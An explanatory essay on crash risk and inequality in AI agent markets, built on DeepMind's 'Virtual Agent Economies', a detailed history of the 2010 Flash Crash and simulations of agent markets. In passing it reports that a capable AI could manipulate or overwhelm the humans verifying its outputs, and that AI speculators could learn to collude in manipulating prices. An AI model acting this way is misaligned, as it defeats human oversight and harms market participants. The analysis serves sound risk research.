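# Systemic risk and inequality in AI agent markets: Google DeepMind's argument and the Flash Crash analogy

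## The argument of "Virtual Agent Economies"

A virtual agent economy is a set of connected digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, on behalf of a person or organisation. It usually combines a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with an ordinary program that keeps the model running and on task. Companies already offer early versions to both buyers and sellers. When Microsoft introduced *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulator for agent markets, it cited OpenAI's Operator, which can complete purchases for a customer, and Shopify's Sidekick, which helps merchants run their shops.

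Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that people should design AI agent markets deliberately and partly insulate them from the human economy. Otherwise, they fear, fast agents could set off financial crashes too quickly for humans to step in, and people with better agents would gain at the expense of people with worse ones. Tomašev submitted the paper on 12 September 2025. All seven authors list Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as an affiliation, and William Cunningham also lists the University of Toronto. They state that the opinions are their own.

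"Virtual Agent Economies" is a conceptual paper, with no experiment or model of its own. It draws on other people's studies, the history of financial markets and imagined scenarios, and concedes that "a purely theoretical approach is insufficient". It proposes that regulators, companies and academics try small agent economies first, for example to run the energy grid of a university campus.

### What a sandbox economy is

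"Virtual Agent Economies" also calls a virtual agent economy a "sandbox economy". In computing, a sandbox is usually a closed environment where a program can run without damaging anything outside. The paper uses the word more loosely, for agent economies that vary along two dimensions. The first is origin. People can build an agent economy intentionally, or it can emerge as a side effect of many people adopting agents. The second is permeability, meaning how far events inside the agent economy can affect the human economy, and the reverse. The word "sandbox" barely fits an emergent, fully permeable agent economy, which Tomašev and colleagues accept would amount to AI agents simply taking part in the existing economy. They keep the word because it lets them contrast that outcome with others.

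One example in "Virtual Agent Economies" is a holiday booking. Two people want the same accommodation for the same date, and their assistants, A and B, both try to get it through a third agent, C. Each assistant knows its user's wider tastes. One user cares most about being close to the beach and the other about public transport, and only one needs a fitness centre. A and B negotiate and bid. If A gives way, B pays A in a virtual currency made for agents, which A can spend later on a request that matters more to its own user.

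Even when all the bargaining over a room happens between machines, an assistant has to be able to book a real room to be useful. "Virtual Agent Economies" says that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". It uses the term "insulation" for design choices that lower permeability, such as a separate currency for agents, and says that insulation "may only ever be partial in the best of circumstances". The paper offers no way of measuring permeability, but notes that it depends partly on the share of all economic activity that passes through the agent economy.

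In December 2025, four of the seven authors and a new co-author, Sébastien Krier, returned to this difficulty in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), where they call it the "leakage problem". An agent market has economic value because it can affect the world, but failures can escape through any channel that lets it do so. They favour a sandbox with explicit channels and someone monitoring and controlling each one. They leave open where to set the controls, and suggest prototyping several market designs on narrow uses to find out.

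### Why the authors expect an accidental one

"Virtual Agent Economies" assumes that, unless something changes, a vast and probably permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. It argues that a new economic layer is "inevitable" because the number of agents is growing rapidly and common technical standards have arrived. Two of these standards are Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers communicate, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data.

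That is decent evidence that agents will trade, but much weaker evidence about how the markets will be structured. The Microsoft researchers thought the structure "remains uncertain". Only customers or only businesses might use agents, companies might run closed platforms ("walled gardens"), or agents might deal freely across an open market. A walled garden that took ordinary money would still be permeable in the sense used in "Virtual Agent Economies", but one company would control access and could cut it off. "Virtual Agent Economies" recommends open standards that let any agent deal with any other, because walled gardens would limit what agents can do and weaken competition. This recommendation is in tension with the paper's case for insulation, since the same openness lets a failure spread to more places.

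"Virtual Agent Economies" also argues that nobody can lower permeability alone, because it results from everyone's choices together. This makes it a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly by itself but helps to produce a result that most would rather avoid. The paper cites the economist Thomas Schelling on this point. In an interview with him, the Richmond Fed recalled his example of ice hockey players, who would not voluntarily wear helmets even after one of them had suffered a severe head injury. A player who wears a helmet alone may give up a small advantage to opponents who go without, so each waits for a rule that binds everybody.

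"Virtual Agent Economies" doesn't work through the incentives for agents, but the parallel would be roughly this. A company whose agents use a separate currency, or wait for a person's approval, loses customers to a rival whose agents pay immediately from an ordinary bank account. The rival's customers get the convenience, while the whole economy bears the added risk of a crash. This is plausible but conjectural, and it would fail if customers came to prefer the slower, safer service or if a regulator imposed a common rule early.

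### Crashes that spread

The first part of the argument about risk draws on high-frequency trading (HFT), in which computers buy and sell in fractions of a second and hold what they buy only briefly. *Crashes and high frequency trading*, a review for the UK government, describes HFT as the "ultra-high-speed version of algorithmic trading".

Such a market can fall a long way without any bad news because its liquidity is limited. Liquidity is the ease with which a trader can sell something at once without moving its price much. Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so intermediaries buy from sellers and sell later, but they can carry only so much risk. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) describes a theoretical model in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms the intermediaries, who then go on buying only after the price drops enough to compensate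 them.

If the damage spreads until it harms a whole market or economy, the problem is one of systemic risk. Min and Borch (2021) trace this risk in automated markets to complex interactions and to "tight coupling", which means that each part reacts to the others with very little delay or slack. Tomašev and colleagues see the same features in a future agent economy. Their reasoning, with the basis for each step in brackets, is:

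1. Markets in which fast automated traders react to one another can collapse in ways that nobody intended, as in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. (Cited studies.)
2. AI agents will trade at similar speeds in similarly connected markets. (Analogy with HFT.)
3. So markets of AI agents could collapse in a similar way. (Conclusion.)
4. In a permeable agent economy, a collapse on the inside can reach the human economy. (Nearly true by definition.)
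5. Without deliberate design, the agent economy will be highly permeable. (Conjecture.)
6. So a crash among agents could cause "widespread financial harm" to people. (Conclusion.)

"Virtual Agent Economies" says that algorithms "triggered" the 2010 collapse, qualifying this only with the remark that it "is thought to be the explanation". The four sources it cites support this claim less than they appear to. One is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey that three of the seven DeepMind authors also co-wrote. It notes that, according to more recent studies, high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Another is the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, who found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. In a 2014 version of the study, they wrote that these traders "did not cause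 the Flash Crash". *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash* (Borch, 2016) is mostly about why people keep invoking the event. Borch suggests that it appeals to familiar fears of technology and of herding.

The argument still holds in a weaker form. Fast traders that deepen a fall started by something else are still a danger, though a different one from algorithms that start a collapse themselves. The difference matters for design because designers would then need to test how agents behave after a shock.

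The inference from high-frequency trading to AI agents is harder to assess. "Virtual Agent Economies" acknowledges that trading algorithms are "far simpler than the advanced AI we consider". A more capable agent might recognise an absurd price and refuse to sell at it, or it might find new strategies that make the market less stable. Hammond and colleagues observed in early 2025 that researchers had studied such instabilities mainly in small, abstract games with simple AI systems.

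Permeability means that events in the agent economy can affect the human economy and vice versa, so the uncertainty is about how large those effects would be. Most people might not notice if a market that handled a few holiday bookings failed, but they would notice the failure of one that carried a large share of a country's payments.

### Too fast for human oversight

The argument about oversight is shorter:

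1. Autonomous AI systems can make "thousands of decisions in an instant". (An assertion, with no study cited.)
2. People cannot check decisions at that rate, so "real-time human oversight will often be impossible". (Inference, with HFT as the analogy.)
3. So guardrails must be in place before trading starts. (Conclusion.)

The argument about speed is the most secure of the three because it doesn't depend on the disputed history of the 2010 Flash Crash. Whatever starts a crash, a person who needs a minute to understand it can't stop it if it takes only seconds. Hammond and colleagues add that competition pushes traders towards agents that act much faster than their human overseers. "Virtual Agent Economies" qualifies its claim with "often". It expects that certain domains may always require active human decisions, and it would have automated overseers pass the hardest cases to human experts.

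The argument assumes, however, without stating it, that agents must run at full speed. A market could make large or unusual transactions wait for a person. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues themselves consider slowing agents down, for instance by placing a very small tax on each interaction between them, though they warn that this also has risks. The main obstacle may therefore be the collective action problem more than the speed of computers, since a company that slows its own agents loses business to competitors that don't.

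That follow-up paper also gives people a larger role at the boundary of the sandbox, calling for human verification before agents' outputs affect real-world systems. It warns that this "may prove insufficient", because a highly capable system could manipulate the people doing the checking or overwhelm them with requests. On this view, advance guardrails would still be necessary, though their designers would have to get them right without having seen the failure they are meant to prevent.

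### Better agents, better deals

The argument about inequality has nothing to do with crashes. It would apply to an agent economy that worked smoothly every day.

1. Agents will differ in capability, and in their access to tools, budgets, computing power and data. (Observation, extended to future agents.)
2. When two agents negotiate, the more capable one tends to get the better deal for its user. (Cited study.)
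3. Agents will negotiate far more often than people do, and this will multiply the advantage. (Conjecture, with HFT as the analogy.)
4. Richer people and companies will be able to obtain more capable agents. (Conjecture, drawing on earlier discussions of AI assistants and multi-agent risk.)
5. So the gains from better agents will pay for still better agents, and inequality will grow. (Conclusion.)

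The cited study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), simulates language models haggling over prices. Tomašev and colleagues call this evidence "preliminary".

"Virtual Agent Economies" introduces the idea of high-frequency negotiation (HFN), very fast bargaining between AI agents, named by analogy with HFT. It predicts that users will want their assistants to negotiate at ever higher frequency to get the best deals. The paper says the extra computing power could be used to find outcomes that suit more people, as when one assistant sells its place in the holiday booking to another whose user wants it more. But a greater volume of interactions "may make it easier for outcome asymmetries to manifest", and HFN may therefore "benefit some substantially more than others". The paper then qualifies the whole idea by saying that "there are no absolutes, the details always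 matter".

"Virtual Agent Economies" suggests that a good agent may be worth more than a comparable advantage is in today's markets "simply due to the frequency" of interaction. But frequency alone does not increase the loss from having a weak agent. If someone spends $20,000 a year through an agent that pays 2% too much on every purchase, the loss is $400, whether the agent makes 50 purchases or 5,000. HFN would multiply the loss only if agents bargained over more value in total or the winners reinvested their gains. Agents might bargain over more value by haggling over things that now have a fixed price or no price, such as a place in a queue. The holiday example is of this kind, since travellers today seldom pay strangers to give up a booking.

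"Virtual Agent Economies" warns most strongly that people who profit from better agents will reinvest the gains in better agents still. It describes a "dangerous feedback loop" in which "economic advantage buys superior agentic capability", which then extracts further "rents", meaning income that comes from a favourable position rather than from producing more. The best agents could exploit regulatory loopholes, monopolise digital resources and use information that other agents lack, leading in the extreme case to an "algorithmically-enforced class structure". The paper's evidence shows only that better agents get better deals. The loop also depends on the best agents staying expensive, and most of their advantage would disappear if cheap agents soon bargained almost as well. The paper's main proposal for preventing the inequality is to give every user's agent an equal budget in auctions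 for shared resources, although it concedes that more capable agents may also bid more cleverly.

"Virtual Agent Economies" also warns that agents may replace human workers and shift income towards the owners of capital, which could widen inequality even if every agent bargained equally well.

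## What happened in the Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered most of the loss in under half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was at one point down nearly 1,000 points. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the plunge briefly erased $1 trillion in market value.

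The crash started in the market for the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose value follows an index of 500 large US companies. The contract trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and each one was then worth a little over $50,000. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall in the price of shares they own.

Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official report on 30 September 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues quote its chronology at length, and a December 2010 version of their study adds prices timed to the second.

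### From 2:32 to 3:08

Traders were already nervous before the crash. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, blamed much of the day's anxiety on worsening economic news from Europe and concluded that the crash had "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). As buyers withdrew, depth in the E-mini, meaning the number of contracts that buyers have standing orders to buy, fell from about 100,000 at the start of the day to below 50,000 by mid-afternoon (Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an SEC official about the investigation). Few traders could have noticed, because the visible orders, those closest to the current price, stayed stable for most of the afternoon.

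The main events followed in this order (all times are Eastern):

- 2:32:00. A mutual fund group started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it already held. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
- 2:41 to 2:44. The E-mini fell by about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, so share prices fell too.
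- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27. High-frequency traders bought and resold contracts among themselves at great speed. They traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
- 2:45:28. The E-mini had fallen from 1,127.75 to 1,056, a loss of 6.4%. Depth was down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of its level that morning. The exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds.
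- 2:45:33. Trading resumed, and within seconds the price began to climb.
- 3:08. The E-mini was nearly back where it had started.

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the rest by 2:51, while the price was rising.

Many individual shares did worst after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny or less. Many of the sellers were ordinary investors with stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale if the price falls to a set level.

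The SEC's staff spent the summer interviewing the firms that had stopped buying. The firms said that prices were moving too fast, that they had hit their internal risk limits, and that they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or data errors. Berman gives the example of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, whose shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next. He found it hard to understand why nobody in the market would put up $25 million to buy them at the 23% discount.

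### Why the selling sped up

The program's rule treated high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. That is often reasonable, but volume includes every trade, and the same contract can trade many times without reaching a buyer who wants to keep it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. Fast intermediaries buy them and trade contracts back and forth among themselves until volume reaches 20,000 a minute. The program then sells 1,800, even though no new buyers have entered the market.

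Actual volume rose far more than this. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so a program that kept strictly to 9% of volume would have sold nearly eight times as fast.

The same fund group had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. For that sale it combined manual trading with several programs that considered price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, selling 75,000 contracts took about 20 minutes. This is good evidence that the rule mattered, though with only two sales to compare, other differences between the two days could also explain part of the result. The regulators' staff, quoted by the SEC Historical Society, similarly concluded that in a stressed market, automatic execution of a large sell order can set off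 extreme price moves, especially if the program ignores prices.

In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house, with fraud and market manipulation. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing large orders that one intends to cancel. The CFTC said he was significantly responsible for the order imbalance in the E-mini. But researchers who later examined the whole order book, millisecond by millisecond, thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash.

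### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data, which covered every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and showed which of more than 15,000 accounts had made it. They classed an account as an intermediary if, on the three days before the crash, it bought and sold all day but held little at any moment. They labelled the 16 most active of these "High Frequency Traders" and the others "Market Makers".

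Neither group could have absorbed the sale. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts during the four days, less than a tenth of what the fund group was selling. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. A third group bought most of that excess. It included arbitrageurs who could limit their risk by selling shares at the same time.

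Kirilenko and colleagues then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with prices. From this, they found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell, while the market makers' pattern changed. Such a test can miss a small change, and the researchers do not draw conclusions about cause from it.

High-frequency traders often took the last few contracts available at the best price, just before the price moved. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34% of the sales in which the seller accepted a waiting buyer's price, but 55% of the last such sales before the price fell. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues argue that this habit slightly speeds up price changes on a calm day, and that the same behaviour can make a fall worse on a bad day. High-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the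 pause, as prices dropped further.

The evidence from the stock market is less favourable to high-frequency firms. Berman reports that 17 of these firms went from roughly neutral to selling aggressively in the 15 minutes before 2:45, then cut back their trading considerably. He concluded that they did not directly cause the wave of selling but "did ride that wave down".

Tomašev and colleagues claim that trading algorithms triggered the collapse, which is only partly right. An automated program did start the selling, but it was using a very simple rule to carry out one investor's decision, and Kirilenko and colleagues do not blame interaction among high-frequency firms for starting the crash. Tomašev and colleagues also cite a 2014 simulation by Vuorenmaa and Wang, which comes closer to supporting their claim. According to the summary by Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024) in *High-Frequency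 Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, high-frequency traders create a vicious feedback loop, but a large institutional sale has to set it off.

### A broken link between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer a different explanation, which Tomašev and colleagues do not mention in their account of the crash. Investors who want to own the S&P 500 can buy E-mini futures or shares in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices together. When a large seller pushes down the E-mini's price, they buy there and quickly resell elsewhere, so the seller in effect reaches buyers in every market. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the buyers in one market, who may be few (Menkveld, 2017).

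The two economists found that prices in different markets diverged shortly before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. At the widest gap, buyers of SPY were offering over 1% more than sellers of the E-mini were asking. Normally an arbitrageur would take that profit at once. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the fund group sold most of its contracts after prices in the two markets had diverged. He and Menkveld estimate that this cost the group between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of the sale. On this account, the group helped cause the crash and also lost money in it.

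Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and the order of events doesn't establish causation. Arbitrageurs might have pulled out because they saw trouble coming, which would make the broken link partly a symptom. The explanation is also compatible with the official one, since a sale that exceeds local demand does more damage when outside buyers are missing. But it complicates any plan to protect markets by separating them. Arbitrage spread the fall from futures to shares, but it also brought in buyers, and the E-mini was worse off when it stopped.

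### What makes a crash deep

Researchers can use a simulation to test how 6 May might have gone with a slower selling program or more patient traders. Gao and colleagues built an artificial E-mini market in which five kinds of trader follow fixed rules, in steps of a tenth of a second. They matched it to real prices from the morning of 6 May, then added a large seller that followed the 9% rule. The simulated price fell by about 7%, which was close to the real fall by their measure.

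That match is weak evidence by itself, because they had adjusted several settings to get it, including raising the size of the sale to 120,000 contracts. Their more useful experiments changed one setting at a time. Kårvik, Noss and colleagues at the Bank of England built a comparable model of the sterling-dollar market in *The deeds of speed* (2018).

Taken with the record of 2010, the simulations point to five conditions that make a crash deep:

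1. Someone has a lot to sell and ignores the price. In the model by Gao and colleagues, the crash got worse as the seller's share of volume rose to 5%. Beyond that it barely changed, because the total amount for sale was fixed and long-term investors would buy it all once the price was low enough.
2. Intermediaries can hold little compared with the size of the sale. When they could hold unlimited amounts, there was no crash. But raising a low limit somewhat made the crash worse, since the intermediaries bought more before reaching the limit and then had more to dump.
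3. Long-term buyers are much slower than intermediaries. In the standard version of the model, these buyers could act once every ten seconds and intermediaries every tenth of a second. When both could act equally often, the crash shrank to a small shock. Kårvik and colleagues likewise found that flash crashes became more common as fast traders traded more often relative to slow ones.
4. Selling leads automatically to more selling. The 9% rule did this through volume and stop-loss orders did it through price. In the Bank of England model, flash crashes come from fast traders whose behaviour reinforces price movements.
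5. Links to other markets fail, so outside buyers don't arrive. Here the evidence is the work of Menkveld and Yueshen on 2010.

The model by Gao and colleagues probably exaggerates the role of intermediaries. Its simulated intermediaries absorb the early selling almost alone, then dump their holdings when they reach their limits. In the real market, arbitrageurs and similar traders absorbed most of the excess selling. The result on speed is more persuasive because two separate models produce it. It concerns the gap between fast and slow traders, so very fast trading need not be dangerous if the buyers who end a crash are also fast.

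### The five-second pause

A trading pause directly addresses that gap in speed by giving slower buyers time to arrive. The exchange's system stopped trading when the next trade would have moved the price by more than six index points. For five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction that used the waiting orders to set a single starting price.

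The price stopped falling as soon as trading paused, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of short pauses with coordinated reopenings. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but the price might have turned anyway once it was low enough to attract buyers. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, which has no pause, the price stayed near its low for about a minute and then rebounded. Kårvik and colleagues provide better evidence that pauses help, since adding automatic pauses to their model made flash crashes smaller and rarer.

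The pause in E-mini trading did not directly help individual shares, many of which collapsed afterwards. The stock market's market-wide circuit breakers were never triggered, according to extracts from the official report in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. Many firms had their own pauses, but these started at different times and worked differently, and each firm that stopped trading left fewer buyers for everyone else. Within months, the SEC approved a trial of common pauses for any large company's shares that moved 10% or more in five minutes.

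### The damage

On 6 May, the fund group lost money by selling billions of dollars' worth of futures at poor prices, and some small investors lost money when their stop-loss orders went through at absurd prices. Exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades. Yueshen adds that the crash made some ordinary investors distrust financial markets.

The crash was over in 36 minutes and did no clear lasting damage to the real economy (jobs, production and everyday spending). Most prices recovered the same afternoon. In 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues judged that such events probably have little effect on how well markets direct money and spread risk, but they did not measure this. Smaller versions are common. Gao and colleagues cite a count of more than 18,000 "mini flash crashes" in US shares between 2006 and 2011. The concern at the Bank of England was that crashes might become more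 frequent or last longer, and discourage investment by making people doubt the prices at which they could trade.

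## Whether AI agent markets could crash in the same way

AI agents that trade shares could deepen a crash, because all the shares in a company have one public price, and a rushed sale by one agent lowers it for everyone. Agents that bargain over hotel rooms or office supplies mostly don't share a price in this way. If one of them sells a room far too cheaply, the owner of the hotel next door doesn't have to match the price and may never hear of it.

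The conditions that made the 2010 crash deep therefore carry over unevenly:

| Condition | Agents trading shares | Agents bargaining over goods |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has a lot to sell and ignores the price | Likely, if many agents follow automatic rules for cutting risk | Rare, since most agents buy things for people to use |
| Intermediaries can hold little | As true as in 2010 | Matters less, since shops can keep unsold stock |
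| Long-term buyers are slow | True while people make the decision to buy | Matters less, since few sellers must sell within minutes |
| Selling leads to more selling | Yes, through the shared price | Only if agents copy one another's prices |
| Links to other markets fail | Possible | Few such links exist |

A market where agents bargain over goods would be more like a stock market if the agents resold what they bought or took their prices from a single feed. For instance, if thousands of assistants traded holiday bookings at a posted price, a rush to sell could lower the price and prompt more selling.

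In financial markets, many small sellers acting together can have the same effect as one large seller. AI agents might sell together because they share a model, data or rules. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, warned that agents which respond alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, adds that human buyers might stay away, because people hesitate to buy during a fall they can't explain, and they may be unable to explain prices that come from AI agents' reasoning. He offers this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

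It is unclear whether AI traders would behave alike. Brunnermeier cites a study by Anand and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms coordinated more than language models, which behaved in varied and unpredictable ways.

Collusion is a separate danger that comes from planning rather than speed. Brunnermeier draws on work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji on AI speculators, which can learn to coordinate without communicating. These speculators could together push up a price and then sell, with no single trader large enough for a regulator to identify as the manipulator.

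### How much trade runs through agents

AI agents still have a limited role in both trading and shopping. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That would be about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period in 2025.

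Other estimates of agents' share of orders vary by a factor of 25. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that agents placed about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives 0.4% of online transactions but only 0.2% of their value. Those two figures are hard to reconcile with data from the fraud-prevention company Forter, which show an average of $218 for agent orders and $98 for direct purchases. If agents place larger orders than people do, their share of value should be higher than their share of transactions.

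Agent orders have grown very fast from this low base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted 197 times as many in late November as in the 2025 peak season. Low trust may limit how long this growth continues. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

Even these figures overstate how much agents trade with one another. Only 20% of the agent orders in Forter's network went through a commerce protocol, a technical standard for purchases by software. Most of the rest went through shops' ordinary web pages, and filling in a checkout form at the listed price involves no bargaining.

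Agent orders are also concentrated in one agent. Meta's Muse placed 53% of them in the week of Black Friday, according to *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026). A fault in Muse could therefore affect more than half of all agent orders at once, though for now that is a tiny part of online shopping.

### A model of agents that manage savings

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, by independent researcher Kohli (2026), simulates an "agentic wealth layer", in which AI agents manage many clients' savings and place the trades themselves. Such agents don't yet exist at scale, but the paper cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 22% used AI to help with their portfolio decisions. The simulated market contains cash and the shares of 20 large US companies, with underlying price movements drawn from real returns between 1990 and 2022.

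Each agent bases its view of every share partly on a signal common to all AI models, partly on its own model provider and partly on its client's circumstances. It also runs an automatic risk check every day. In the standard version, half of the agents sell when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their client's exposure once the client has lost more than 15%. Clients consult their agents more often after a big market move, so more agents trade at the same time. Their sales lower prices, which affects the next day's risk checks.

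Kohli first works out this loop for a simplified market in which every extra sale moves the price by the same amount:

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − κ), where κ = πελα ÷ D

Here α is the share of the market that agents manage, π is the fraction of the money they manage that is under an automatic selling rule, and ε is how much selling the rule triggers for a given fall in price. λ is how strongly sales move the price, and D is the market's capacity to absorb them. Together they give κ (kappa), the extra price fall that one round of automatic selling causes, as a fraction of the fall that set it off.

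If κ is 0.5, a 2% fall triggers sales that lower the price by another 1%, then another 0.5%, and so on, for a total of 4%. If κ is 0.8, the total is 10%. If κ is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, so the fall doesn't stop. The formula therefore implies that this happens once agents' share of the market reaches a critical level, α* = D ÷ (πελ).

The full model never reaches that point. Its effect on price grows with the square root of the unabsorbed sales, so each extra sale moves the price less than the last and the cascade dies out. Kohli also tested the model without this diminishing effect and with a selling rule for every agent. Even then, with agents managing 20% of the market, the estimate of κ reached only 0.06, enough to make a fall about 6% larger. The danger in the model comes mainly from how much the agents sell together, and much less from the loop.

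In the worst 1% of five-day periods, agents lowered the share index by at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These losses were about one and a half to two times those from a conventional robo-adviser that had the same views and reviewed each client once a month. The ratio is uncertain because the comparison used three runs at each setting.

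Kohli then replayed past crises with agents added. The 20 shares fell by 39.7% in the 2020 crash, and agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. They deepened the 1998 fall by 2.5 points. In 2008 they made the final low slightly shallower, because they sold early and started buying back before the bottom. The replay may count some selling twice, since real investors with similar automatic rules had probably already affected 2020 prices.

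The model runs in one-day steps, so it can't produce a crash that lasts minutes. It resembles the crash of October 1987 more than that of May 2010. In 1987, investors had $60–90 billion under "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling shares by formula as prices fell.

Sharing an AI model mattered less than sharing a selling rule. One provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli calculates that, at this concentration, the views of any number of clients' agents are only as varied as those of two independent investors. But agents acting on a view about one company mostly move money into another company's shares, so market-wide losses did not rise with concentration. Concentration mattered when false information reached one provider's agents. The index fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, compared with 0.19% if it served 10%.

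The remedies that worked were those that changed the automatic trading:

| Remedy | Change in the worst losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No measurable change |
| Random noise in each agent's views | Up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | 52% smaller |
| A cap on agents' total trading when it surges | 27% to 59% smaller, depending on the cap |
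| Spread trades, varied settings and a medium cap together | 63% smaller |

The tightest cap applied on 54% of days, which would heavily restrict ordinary trading. The combined version used a looser cap, which applied on only 0.7% of days. The combination had no measurable cost to clients and still cut the losses by 59% to 70% when Kohli varied 14 of the model's assumptions.

### A town where prices hardly moved

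In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated something closer to bargaining over goods. They put 100 language-model agents in a copy of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and other places. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages.

The researchers compared two-week runs in which one tourist arrived every two hours with runs in which six arrived every hour. With 12 times as many arrivals, businesses took in 4.62 times as much money. Wages were almost the same (1.03 times as high), and owners changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices on their menus. Gifts of money hardly circulated. Twenty agents who were each given 5,000 rupees still held 96.7% of the money 13 days later.

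During the 2010 Flash Crash, each fall in price triggered more selling. In the simulated town, a large change in demand affected sales but went no further, because hardly any agents responded to it. The agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions.

This is only modest evidence that such markets are safe from crashes. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that their design made the starting prices partly sticky. They also tested a rise in demand, in a town where nobody held assets they might have to sell in a hurry. Agents that neglect to adjust their prices could instead make shortages or surpluses last longer than they should.

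Neither simulation can show how likely a crash is. Kohli had to assume the agents' share of the market. The agents in Kohli's simulation also follow fixed rules, so they can't recognise an absurd price and refuse to sell, or find a way to profit from other agents' forced sales. The simulation leaves out arbitrageurs, who might soften a fall or make it worse. Regmi and colleagues used real language models, but every outcome they measured changed when they swapped one model for another. Brunnermeier expects this problem in any simulation with AI agents, since results may shift with the model version, the prompt or the policy in force. He recommends using such simulations to explore scenarios and stress-test markets.

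### Whether the proposed remedies would work

Tomašev and colleagues suggest insulating the agent economy with its own currency, or with several specialised ones, so that trouble in one network of agents is less likely to spread to others. People might be able to exchange these currencies for ordinary money, under regulation and with some human oversight.

That exchange is the weak point, because a currency that people can freely buy and sell has a single public price, which deals over hotel rooms lack. If users lost confidence in the currency, their agents could all try to sell it at once, causing a kind of crash that the insulation itself had made possible. Limits on conversion would slow the selling, but they would also trap people's money in the currency. People would also have to switch to it from ordinary money, which agents already spend. Stripe's digital wallet, for example, connects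 AI assistants to their users' bank accounts.

Brunnermeier proposes separate markets, one for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI, so that people could keep trading if the AI market failed. A human market would also help human traders maintain their skills. He accepts that a single market has more liquidity and spreads risk better in normal times.

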